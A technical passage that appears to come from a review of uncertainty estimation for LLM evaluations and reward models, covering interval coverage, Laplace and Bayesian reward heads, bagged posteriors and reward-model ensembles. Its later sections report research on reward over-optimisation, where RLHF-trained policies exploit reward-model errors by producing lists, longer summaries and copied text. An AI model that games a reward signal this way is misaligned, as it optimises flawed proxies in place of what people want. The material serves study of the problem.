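Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often different intervals contain the true value. They simulated a language model answering independent questions, each either right or wrong, which is the same mathematical problem as independent wins and losses. They drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and generated 200 datasets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all. For every dataset they computed five intervals:

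- the normal approximation behind the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side;
- the bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples;
- the Bayesian credible interval with a uniform prior;
- the Wilson interval;
- the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the stated coverage.

The normal approximation and the bootstrap had coverage well below the stated level. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Bayesian and Wilson intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

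Much of the trouble comes from true values near 0 or 1. Suppose A's true win rate is 95% and the dataset has 20 comparisons. A wins all 20 with probability 36%, and the normal approximation then gives a zero-width interval at 100%, which misses the true rate. Across all possible outcomes, its coverage is only 64%. The Wilson interval and the uniform-prior credible interval both reach 92%, slightly below the nominal 95%.

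The good result for the Bayesian intervals is less informative than it looks, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior. When the prior and the model match how the data arise, a 95% credible interval must, by probability theory, contain the true value in exactly 95% of datasets on average. The simulation was therefore a real test only of the other four methods.

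Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with true accuracies drawn from other distributions, while keeping the uniform prior for the analysis. They used Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100), which centre on 50%, 83% and 17%. The credible intervals were now too wide in small datasets because the uniform prior allowed for extreme accuracies that rarely occurred, but the excess width shrank quickly as questions were added. The results were similar when they fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 datasets for each. Either the Wilson interval or the credible interval is therefore a sensible choice for a small evaluation with independent comparisons. The Bayesian method is easier to extend to other quantities, such as the difference between two systems' accuracies. Its coverage was also good there, while the normal approximation's coverage was again much too low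 in small datasets.

### A normal distribution in place of the posterior

A win rate has a beta posterior only because it is a single number whose likelihood combines easily with a beta prior. For Bradley-Terry scores or a reward model, the likelihood is a product of logistic functions, and multiplying it by a normal prior does not give a standard distribution. The Laplace approximation replaces this posterior with a normal distribution centered at the posterior's peak. The variance is the inverse of the log posterior's curvature at that peak.

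For A's lead $u$ over B, take a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. The curvature at the peak is

$$n\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) + \lambda$$

With 600 wins in 1,000 and $\lambda = 1$, this is 240 + 1, and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{241}$, or 0.064. The textbook formula gave 0.065, so the prior has almost no effect here.

The approximation is less accurate in small samples. With 20 wins out of 20 and the same prior, the peak is at 2.13 and the approximate interval for the lead is 0.98 to 3.28. Numerical integration of the actual posterior gives 1.10 to 3.48, because the actual posterior has a longer tail towards large leads, which a symmetric distribution cannot reproduce. The choice of prior makes a bigger difference here than the approximation. In win rates, the actual interval is 75% to 97% under this prior, compared with 84% to 99.9% under the uniform prior.

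### Uncertainty in a linear reward head

In a reward model, a language model converts a prompt and a response into an embedding $z$, which is a list of numbers. A linear head then computes the reward $\theta^\top z$, the sum of these numbers weighted by $\theta$. *RewardUQ* describes the Laplace approximation for the case where the embeddings stay fixed and only the weights $\theta$ are uncertain.

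Let $d_i = z_i^{+} - z_i^{-}$ be the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected response in comparison $i$. With a normal prior of variance $1/\lambda$ on each weight, the log of the posterior is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma(\theta^\top d_i) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. The second penalises large weights, as developers often do in ordinary training. (If the developer minimises the average loss instead of the sum, a penalty weight of $\lambda$ corresponds to a prior precision of $n\lambda$. Forgetting this factor can badly distort the error bars.) Differentiating twice and changing the sign gives the curvature matrix

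$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad p_i = \sigma(\theta^\top d_i)$$

evaluated at the peak, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The approximate posterior for the weights is a normal distribution with covariance $H^{-1}$. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the weights, its standard deviation follows directly:

$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

Each comparison adds one term to $H$. The term is larger when the two embeddings are farther apart, since a pair of nearly identical responses carries little information about the weights. It is also proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is 0.25 when the predicted chance of a win is 50% but only about 0.05 when it is 95%.

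$H$ depends on the verdicts only through the fitted weights. Two datasets with the same pairs and the same fitted weights therefore have the same error bars, even if the verdicts in one fit the Bradley-Terry model much worse.

### One well-covered direction and one sparse direction

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, one for clarity and one for legal accuracy. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons. In 990 of them, the responses differ only in clarity, by one point, and judges prefer the clearer response 704 times. In the other 10, the responses differ only in legal accuracy, also by one point, and judges prefer the more accurate response 8 times. With $\lambda = 1$, the fitted weight is 0.90 for both coordinates, so the reward model predicts a 71% chance that judges will prefer a response that is one point better in either coordinate and equal in the other.

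Each comparison contributes 0.71 × 0.29, or 0.206, to the curvature. The clarity direction therefore has a curvature of 990 × 0.206 + 1 = 205, and the legal direction has 10 × 0.206 + 1 = 3.06. No pair differs in both coordinates, so the off-diagonal entries of $H$ are zero and the inverse is simple:

$$H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/205 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/3.06 \end{pmatrix}$$

The standard deviation is 0.07 for the clarity weight and 0.57 for the legal weight. The 95% interval for the chance of a win is 68% to 74% for a pair that differs in clarity and 44% to 88% for a pair that differs in legal accuracy. The point predictions are identical, but a developer buying more labels would reduce uncertainty more by choosing pairs that differ in legal accuracy.

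As on a leaderboard, separate error bars can exaggerate the uncertainty of a comparison. Take two responses with embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 1). Their rewards have standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.58, nearly all of it from the legal weight. If each reward gets its own 95% interval and the analyst combines the opposite extremes, the chance of a win could be anywhere from 20% to 96%. But the two responses are equally accurate on the law, so that uncertainty cancels. The right calculation puts the difference between the embeddings into the formula,

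$$\sqrt{(z - z')^\top H^{-1} (z - z')}$$

which gives 0.07, and the interval is again 68% to 74%.

The same cancellation limits how much can be learned from comparisons about the absolute level of a reward. Both responses answer the same prompt, so any coordinate that depends only on the prompt is equal for both and drops out of $d_i$. No amount of comparison data reduces the uncertainty in its weight. That uncertainty may make $u(z)$ much larger, but it doesn't affect which of two responses to the prompt is better.

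Researchers often simplify $H$. The factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ change with every update to the weights, so a developer who collects labels in rounds has to recalculate the whole sum each time. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving the factors out, so that each new comparison just adds a term. Because the factors are never above 0.25, omitting them overstates the information in each comparison at least fourfold. In the example, the standard deviations would fall from 0.07 and 0.57 to 0.03 and 0.30. Their ratio stays similar, so the simplified version can still rank responses by uncertainty, but its values have to be rescaled before they can serve as posterior standard deviations.

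### Beyond the last layer

Fixed embeddings are restrictive because developers usually adjust the language model as well as the head. Low-rank adaptation does this with few computing resources. It freezes each large weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only the thin matrices. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied the Laplace approximation to these adapter weights after ordinary training.

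The reward is no longer linear in the uncertain weights, so they used a linear approximation around the fitted values. If $g$ is the gradient of a response's reward with respect to the adapter weights and $\Sigma$ is their approximate posterior covariance, the variance of the reward is $g^\top \Sigma g$. For a linear head, the gradient is the embedding itself and $\Sigma$ is $H^{-1}$, which gives the earlier formula.

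Yang and colleagues tested the method on best-of-n sampling, where a language model generates many responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Picking from thousands of responses tends to select ones that the reward model overrates. They trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on labels from one with 7 billion, and used the larger model as the standard of quality. They generated 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. When they selected responses by reward alone, quality eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. Subtracting a multiple of the reward's standard deviation or variance before choosing gave considerably better selections.

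This is evidence that the uncertainty estimates were larger where the small reward model was wrong. It does not show that the intervals had the right width, because the experiment used a range of multipliers, and doubling all the standard deviations while halving the multiplier would select the same responses.

### Bayesian reward models in 2025 and 2026

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, again estimated a posterior over only the last layer, a head of about 512 parameters, for which they computed the exact curvature matrix. They used this posterior to choose which pairs of responses to label. The first response was the one with the highest reward in a random draw from the posterior. The second was either another strong candidate or the one whose chance of beating the first was most uncertain,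 with a setting to mix the two criteria.

With 1,400 comparisons, the resulting reward model predicted 59.7% of test verdicts correctly at the best setting, against 56.1% when the pairs were chosen at random. These figures are averages over three runs with 500 test prompts each, and another reward model was used in place of human judges. An accuracy near 60% on 500 items has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gain is encouraging but not firmly established. It is also unclear whether choosing uncertain pairs caused the gain. In a single larger run with 3,500 comparisons, the best result (63.5%, against 54.9% for random pairs) came from the setting that did not select pairs for uncertainty, although the first response still came from a posterior draw.

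Other researchers train a network to output the posterior directly. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model that receives up to 16 example comparisons along with the pair to be judged. It outputs a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\tau$, and the posterior for the chance that the first response wins is Beta($\mu\tau$, $(1-\mu)\tau$). Training rewards fit to the verdict and adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda_N$, for departing from a uniform prior. With more examples, the model's accuracy on the RM-Bench test rose from 60.5% to 70.8%.

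The concentration is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues prove that, if the network could choose its outputs freely for each comparison, the best choice would be

$$\tau^* = 2 + \frac{1}{\lambda_N}, \qquad \mu^* = \frac{1 + 1/\lambda_N}{2 + 1/\lambda_N}$$

The optimum is the Beta posterior for $1/\lambda_N$ wins and no losses. Here $\lambda_N$ is set to $\lambda/N$ for $N$ examples, so with 16 examples and $\lambda = 1$ the optimum is Beta(17, 1), as if judges had compared the same pair 16 times and always agreed. With $\lambda = 0.1$, which was also tried, it is Beta(161, 1). The lower end of the 95% interval moves from 80% to 98% with no change in the data. A trained network shares its parameters across all comparisons and will not reach this optimum exactly, but its intervals still depend heavily on $\lambda$, which is a training setting. An analyst should check their coverage before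 reading them as sampling error.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) model the reward as a sum of non-negative factors, each multiplied by a non-negative weight. Each response has its own factors, but all responses share the same weights. Gamma priors push most of the factors and weights towards zero. Randomness in the factors is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and randomness in the weights is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. The exact posterior is intractable, so they use variational inference, choosing a simpler family of distributions and training a network to find the member that best fits the posterior.

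With 40,000 training comparisons and a language model of 2 billion parameters, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.8% to 74.2%. On a test set where the worse response is deliberately longer, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. These improvements could come from the priors' effect on the point estimates alone. Duan and colleagues evaluated accuracy and robustness but did not test whether the posterior intervals have the stated coverage.

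### What the posterior takes for granted

A posterior describes uncertainty given the prior, the embeddings, the Bradley-Terry form and the assumption that the comparisons are independent. If any of these is wrong, the intervals can be wrong too, and the error can't be detected from the posterior alone.

The prior matters most where data are scarce. Extend the earlier example with a third coordinate in which no training pair differs. The standard deviations of the three weights then depend on $\lambda$ as follows:

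| Comparisons that differ in the coordinate | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

For the third coordinate, the reported uncertainty is just the prior's standard deviation, $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. This improves on the bootstrap in one respect, because a lack of data leads to a wide interval. However, the developer sets that width by choosing $\lambda$, and developers often choose it to maximise accuracy on held-out data rather than to describe what they believed beforehand.

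The embeddings can hide uncertainty. If a language model gives the same embedding to a correct and an incorrect answer about tenancy law, their difference is zero, and so is the standard deviation of the lead. The reward model then gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, with no epistemic uncertainty, even if judges agree unanimously. In *RewardUQ*'s experiments, the Bayesian head did much better with embeddings from a model already tuned to predict preferences than with those from a general one. When the embeddings are trained on the same comparisons, a posterior over the head alone also omits uncertainty about the embeddings. Cercola and colleagues adjusted about 6 million parameters in the last two layers but computed uncertainty for only the 512 or so in the head, treating the others as known.

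If the Bradley-Terry form is wrong, the posterior relies on an incorrect variance for the verdicts. Suppose that for some group of prompts the model predicts a 90% chance of a win, but judges prefer that response only 60% of the time. The curvature there is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09 per comparison, while the actual mean squared error of the prediction is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. The verdicts shift the fitted weights far more than the posterior allows for, so its intervals can be too narrow. They can also be too wide, as they were when ties counted as half a win.

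Finally, $H$ adds one term per comparison as though each were separate evidence, and it would do the same for an accidental copy.

### Averaging posteriors over bootstrap datasets

In *Reproducible parameter inference using bagged posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2024) propose combining the bootstrap with Bayesian analysis as a remedy for a wrong model. The analyst draws a bootstrap dataset, computes the posterior from it as if it were the real data, and repeats this many times. The bagged posterior is the average of these posteriors. In practice, the analyst pools random draws from all of them.

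Its variance is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{bagged}} = \text{average posterior variance} + \text{variance of the posterior means}$$

The average is over the bootstrap datasets. The first part is the model's implied uncertainty. The second comes from how much the estimate varies with the data, and it does not rely on the model's variance being right.

Huggins and Miller illustrate the problem with a model that assumes a standard deviation of 1 for data whose true standard deviation is 5. They simulated six datasets of 100 values each. Five of the six ordinary 95% credible intervals missed the true mean, and many pairs of the ordinary posteriors hardly overlapped. All six intervals from the bagged posteriors contained the true mean.

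They turn this lack of overlap into a test. If a procedure has 95% coverage, intervals from two independent datasets will both contain the true value 0.95², or about 90%, of the time, so they must overlap at least that often. An analyst can run the test without knowing the true value, by splitting a real dataset in two. Huggins and Miller applied it to crime statistics from 1,994 US communities, using a regression with 100 predictors and 50 random splits. In most splits the ordinary posterior's intervals overlapped too rarely, while the bagged posterior passed in all 50 and also predicted held-out communities better. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for correct coverage, since an interval that never changed would also pass.

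Using the same $J$ (curvature) and $I$ (variation of the gradients) as the sandwich formula, the large-sample covariance of the bagged posterior is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(J^{-1} + J^{-1} I J^{-1}\right)$$

when each bootstrap dataset is as large as the original. The second term alone is the correct sampling covariance, so the bagged posterior is never too narrow in large samples, provided the theorem's conditions hold. The price is excess width. If the model is right, the two terms are equal and the variance is doubled. For 600 wins in 1,000, the interval would widen from about 57–63% to 55.7–64.3%. In the example with ties, the ordinary posterior's standard deviation of 0.065 for the lead was already above the correct 0.057, and bagging would raise it to 0.086. Making each bootstrap dataset twice as large as the original restores the right width when the model is correct, but gives up part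 of the protection when it isn't.

In simulations, the ordinary posterior predicted slightly better than the bagged one when the model was correct, but the bagged posterior was sometimes far better when the model was wrong. Bagging helps little with a single win rate without ties, because the mean of a win-or-loss outcome determines its variance. It can help more with reward models, whose predicted probabilities may be wrong for whole classes of prompts.

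How much compute the method needs depends on what has to be refitted. Huggins and Miller used 50 bootstrap datasets for the crime data and got nearly the same answer with 25. For a linear head on fixed embeddings, a developer calculates the embeddings once and fits 25 to 50 small regressions, which takes little compute. If training also changes the reward model's language model, the developer needs 25 to 50 full training runs, the same obstacle that limits the ordinary bootstrap. The theorem also assumes independent examples, and if comparisons are related, both parts of the variance can be too small.

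## Ensembles of reward models

Even when 50 training runs are impractical, developers can often do five. They can train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and use the average of their scores as the reward and their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the predominant approach to uncertainty in reward models. But in many ensembles, every model trains on exactly the same comparisons, so it is unclear how their disagreement relates to the limits of the dataset.

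### The mean and the spread

If member $k$ gives a response the score $r_k$, an ensemble of $K$ members has the mean and standard deviation

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar{r})^2}$$

Suppose five members score two responses to the same prompt:

| Member | First response | Second response | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
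| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The two responses' scores vary more across the ensemble's members than the first response's lead over the second does, because members that score one response highly tend to score the other highly too. All the members predict a 67% to 71% chance that the first response wins. To estimate the uncertainty of a preference, an analyst should therefore calculate the lead within each member and take the standard deviation of the leads.

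Some of the disagreement about single scores may be meaningless, because each member can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing the Bradley-Terry loss. If member 1 added 2 to both scores, its prediction would not change, but the standard deviation for the first response would rise from 0.22 to 1.07. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, remove this freedom with a small penalty on the square of $r(x, y^{+}) + r(x, y^{-})$, which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles and warns that practitioners often overlook the problem.

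A standard deviation estimated from five ensemble members is itself uncertain by about 35%, and one from three members by about 50%. Training more members reduces this uncertainty. Dividing the standard deviation by √5, as one would for the average of five independent measurements, would understate the error in the ensemble's average. Averaging removes some of the randomness of training, but all the members learn from one dataset, so its sampling error remains.

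### Sources of disagreement

A reward model's score for a response depends on the dataset $D$ and on the random seed $s$, which fixes the random choices made during training. The variance of the score across repeated datasets and training runs splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_s[r \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(r \mid D)\big]$$

Uncertainty in a reward model's predictions comes partly from having one finite dataset rather than another, and partly from the randomness of training on a given dataset. An ensemble whose members all train on the same data can only show the uncertainty due to training randomness.

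In the example with clarity and legal accuracy, only 10 of 1,000 comparisons concerned the law, and the posterior standard deviation of the legal weight was 0.57. An ensemble of five linear heads trained from different random starting points would not reflect this uncertainty. The penalised loss has a single minimum, so all five runs would end at the same weights if each ran to completion, and the ensemble's uncertainty estimate would be zero for every response.

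Large networks trained with different random seeds end up with different parameters. Their predictions often agree on responses similar to the training data and diverge on others, so disagreement between seeds can be a useful hint that data are missing. But no theorem guarantees that the size of the disagreement matches a standard error.

| What differs between members | What the disagreement reflects |
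|---|---|
| Resampled or reweighted comparisons | Which comparisons happen to be in the dataset |
| Random starting values and order of examples | Randomness of training on one dataset |
| Separate heads or adapters on a shared model | The same randomness, but only in the parameters that the members do not share |
| Separate pretraining runs | Differences between language models before any training on preferences |

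Only resampling directly expresses uncertainty about the examples, but a member trained on a bootstrap dataset learns from about 63% of the distinct comparisons and may be less accurate as a result. For this reason, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, gave every member the full dataset and varied only the starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples.

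### Does disagreement predict error?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test of ensembles built from pretrained language models. They trained the ensembles on 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on another 50,719. They also used 2,284 comparisons of news summaries to test the models on unfamiliar material. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, random final layer, and training adjusted the whole network. For each member, they also gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, which is a form of bootstrap, and kept those weights throughout training.

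The first test of the ensemble was active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples for people to label. At each step the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one, until it had 4,096 labels. One rule picked the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most. Another selected a member at random and picked the comparison containing the response that this member scored highest. A third did not use disagreement and picked the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. Over five training runs, none of these rules gave significantly better accuracy than random choice.

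That result could mean that the uncertainty estimates were poor, that the selection rules used them badly, or that the comparisons were all about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore tested the estimates directly in a second experiment. They trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then drew artificial verdicts from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured how far their predictions for each comparison were from the truth.

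The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the actual error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value found. (A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities put the comparisons in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) Members trained with the 0-or-2 weights tended to do slightly better than members trained on all the data, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so bootstrapping gave no significant gain.

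The averaged predictions, however, were well calibrated. When the model gave one summary a 70% chance of being preferred, judges preferred it about 70% of the time. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the model predicts 70% for 300 comparisons, but the true chance is 50% for 100 of them, 70% for another 100 and 90% for the rest. The predictions are right on average but off by 20 points in 200 cases, and measuring calibration would not identify those cases.

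A correlation of 0.36 is weak, but even perfect uncertainty estimates would not reach 1, because a prediction with a large standard error can still be close to the truth by luck. If errors are normal and their true standard deviations typically vary by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the exact standard deviations would have a rank correlation of only about 0.38 with the size of the errors. The highest achievable correlation rises if the standard deviations vary more, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 0.36 and 1 is due to the ensemble.

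Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) keeps most of what the pretrained model has learned, so it works well with few comparisons but also leaves the members with much in common. They did not test this explanation, and their experiments covered only one task, summarisation, where random selection may be unusually hard to beat.

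### Members with separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues ran an indirect test a year later. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using different random starting values and a different sample of text for each. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models at each size. One task again used comparisons of Reddit summaries, and another used comparisons of answers from a helpful assistant.

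The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing the best of 64 candidate summaries. Two models made the same choice 43% of the time if they shared the same pretraining, but only 26% if they didn't. For the smallest models, the figures were 59% and 30%.

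Shared pretraining also made errors harder to detect. When one of the largest reward models selected the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. If we take 2.35 as the reference, the first model overrated its choices by 0.53. Comparing it only with models that shared its pretraining would have shown a difference of 0.25, less than half of that error.

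Ensembles also worked better when their members were more varied. Eisenstein and colleagues picked the best of 64 summaries for each prompt and used a larger reward model to judge whether it was better than a single ordinary summary. It was better for 85.3% of prompts when they picked it with a single reward model, 87.3% when they averaged five fine-tuning runs, and 90.0% when they averaged five models with separate pretraining.

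These experiments support the first half of Gleave and Irving's explanation, that shared pretraining makes ensemble members alike. They do not show that disagreement predicts error better when members are pretrained separately, because Eisenstein and colleagues measured agreement and the quality of the chosen responses. Repeating the rank-correlation experiment with separately pretrained members would test this directly.

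Even with a positive result, this disagreement would not measure the sampling error of a preference dataset. Two pretraining runs produce different language models before either is trained on any comparisons, so the reward models built from them might still disagree about unusual responses even with unlimited preference data. This variation is worth knowing about, but collecting another preference dataset of the same size would not reproduce it.

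### Penalising disagreement

A developer can use disagreement between ensemble members without knowing exactly what it measures. Best-of-n sampling and training a language model to earn high scores both eventually favour responses that the reward model overrates. Quality then falls while the scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. If only some members overrate a response, their disagreement can reveal the error.

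Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores of five ensemble members: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. Suppose one response gets scores of 1.5, 0.9, 1.3, 1.1 and 1.2, and another gets 4.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. The responses tie under the first method because both have a mean of 1.2. The first response ranks higher under the two more cautious methods. The lowest scores are 0.9 and 0.4, and with $\lambda$ = 0.5 (and the variance calculated by dividing by 5), the penalised scores are 1.18 and 0.22.

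In their experiment, a reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges, supplying the verdicts and serving as the standard of quality. The ensemble members had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In one condition, the researchers reversed 25% of the verdicts to imitate disagreement among human judges. They then optimised responses both by picking the best of up to 12,500 candidates and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself.

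Neither cautious rule showed over-optimisation when used to pick from many candidates, but averaging the reward models' scores did when a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. Ensembles improved final quality over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean verdicts and about 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. With the cautious rules, a small penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to eliminate over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

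Ensembles that share most of their parameters may give some of the same benefit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three complete reward models with one that has three linear heads on a shared network. With a single reward model, true quality rose and then fell during reinforcement learning. The three-headed model reduced this decline while adding few parameters.

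Coste and colleagues gave all five members the same comparisons, including the same reversed verdicts, so their gains came from the randomness of training rather than resampled data. Their result is good evidence that penalising disagreement helps but, like the best-of-n test by Yang and colleagues, it provides little evidence about whether the standard deviations are the right size. If the 7-billion-parameter model used as the artificial standard overrates some kind of response, the experiment counts that response as good.

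### Errors that every member makes

With human comparisons, Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller benefits from combining an ensemble's scores cautiously. For the largest models choosing among 64 summaries, selecting by the mean score of a separately pretrained ensemble won 90.0% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the mean minus the standard deviation and 88.3% for the lowest score. The two cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only with the smallest models.

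Over-optimisation also returned in reinforcement learning. The table gives the quality of the assistant's answers, as scored by a larger reward model, after training with reward models of 220 million parameters:

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five fine-tuning runs | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean of five pretraining runs | 1.75 | 1.22 |

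Relaxing the penalty made the answers worse in all three cases. Separate pretraining limited the damage but did not prevent it.

All members of an ensemble share some errors. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so the judges showed no obvious preference for lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the answers were lists, and three of the five members led to a similar share when used alone. In the summarization task, the length of the summaries and of the longest passage copied from the original post both doubled. In a third task, where the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

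A penalty on disagreement does not stop these changes, because the members all give the responses similarly high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes responses far from the preference data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. In the summary data, for instance, judges slightly preferred longer summaries. Every member trained on those data could learn to reward length, even far beyond the lengths that the judges saw. Bootstrap resampling would not remove this tendency, because it runs through the whole dataset.

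The same problem affects evaluation, because the larger reward model that scored the responses had learned from the same comparisons as the ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation when they instead used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to judge the responses.

### Ensembles against other methods

Most of this work used one method at a time, but *RewardUQ* compared four under the same conditions. The first was an ensemble of 20 small neural networks, used as heads on a frozen language model. The second was an ensemble of 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own linear head. The third used a language model trained directly on comparisons, where the reward for a response comes from how much training raised its probability. It produced 20 versions of this reward through Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly set a small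 share of the embedding to zero each time. The fourth was the Bayesian linear head. None of the four resampled the comparisons.

The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons, and also trained on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They tested all the models on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. Some reward models started from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others from Skywork models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs.

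Two measures assess calibration. The predictions go into bins according to their size. In bin $m$, with $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, let $\bar{p}_m$ be the average predicted probability, $\underline{p}_m$ the average lower bound and $f_m$ the observed share of wins. The bins for the lower bound are separate from those for the prediction. The measures are

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|f_m - \bar{p}_m|, \qquad \mathrm{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\max(\underline{p}_m - f_m,\, 0)$$

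The first is the expected calibration error of the predictions. The second, the expected bound calibration error, counts only cases where the lower bound is too high. Swapping the two responses turns a lower bound into an upper one, so a single number covers both. If the lower bounds in a bin average 60%, the bin adds a penalty when the response wins 55% of the time but not when it wins 65% of the time. Very wide bounds would therefore score perfectly. A low value rules out one kind of error on average but does not establish that the intervals have the stated coverage.

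The ranking score combines accuracy with confidence. It treats a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. With $T$ correct predictions, $F$ wrong ones, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ confident ones among them, the score is

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

A higher ranking score does not by itself mean better error bars. Suppose a reward model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right and is confident about 400 of those and 40 of its mistakes. Its score is 400/840 − 40/360, or 0.37. If the same model reported no uncertainty, it would count as confident about every comparison, and its score would rise to 800/840 − 200/360, or 0.40. The researchers limited this problem by excluding poorly calibrated settings before choosing among the rest for each method.

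The overlap test also doesn't account for the fact that errors in two scores can cancel when one is subtracted from the other. In the five-member example above, intervals of two standard deviations run from 0.75 to 1.65 for the first response and from 0 to 0.80 for the second. They overlap, so the prediction counts as unconfident, even though every member scores the first response at least 0.7 higher than the second.

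The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model made a large difference. Both kinds of head did much better with Skywork than with Qwen 3 because they rely on fixed embeddings. With Qwen 3, the adapters and the dropout method did better because their training could adapt the language model to the task. Gains diminished as models grew larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

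Calibration was similar across methods. For the Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the calibration error was below 0.1 for the predictions and below 0.01 for the bounds. But the width of the bounds depends partly on the researchers' choice to multiply the standard deviation by 2 for the small heads and for dropout, and by 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

Starting from a Skywork model also makes it harder to draw conclusions about sample size. All 20 heads inherit whatever the shared model learned from 26 million earlier pairs, including its mistakes, so the spread between them leaves out the uncertainty in that learning. The researchers deliberately did not use their reward models to train language models, because reinforcement learning would have added other sources of variation, so the comparison does not show which method would best prevent over-optimisation.

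### Calibration with held-out ratings

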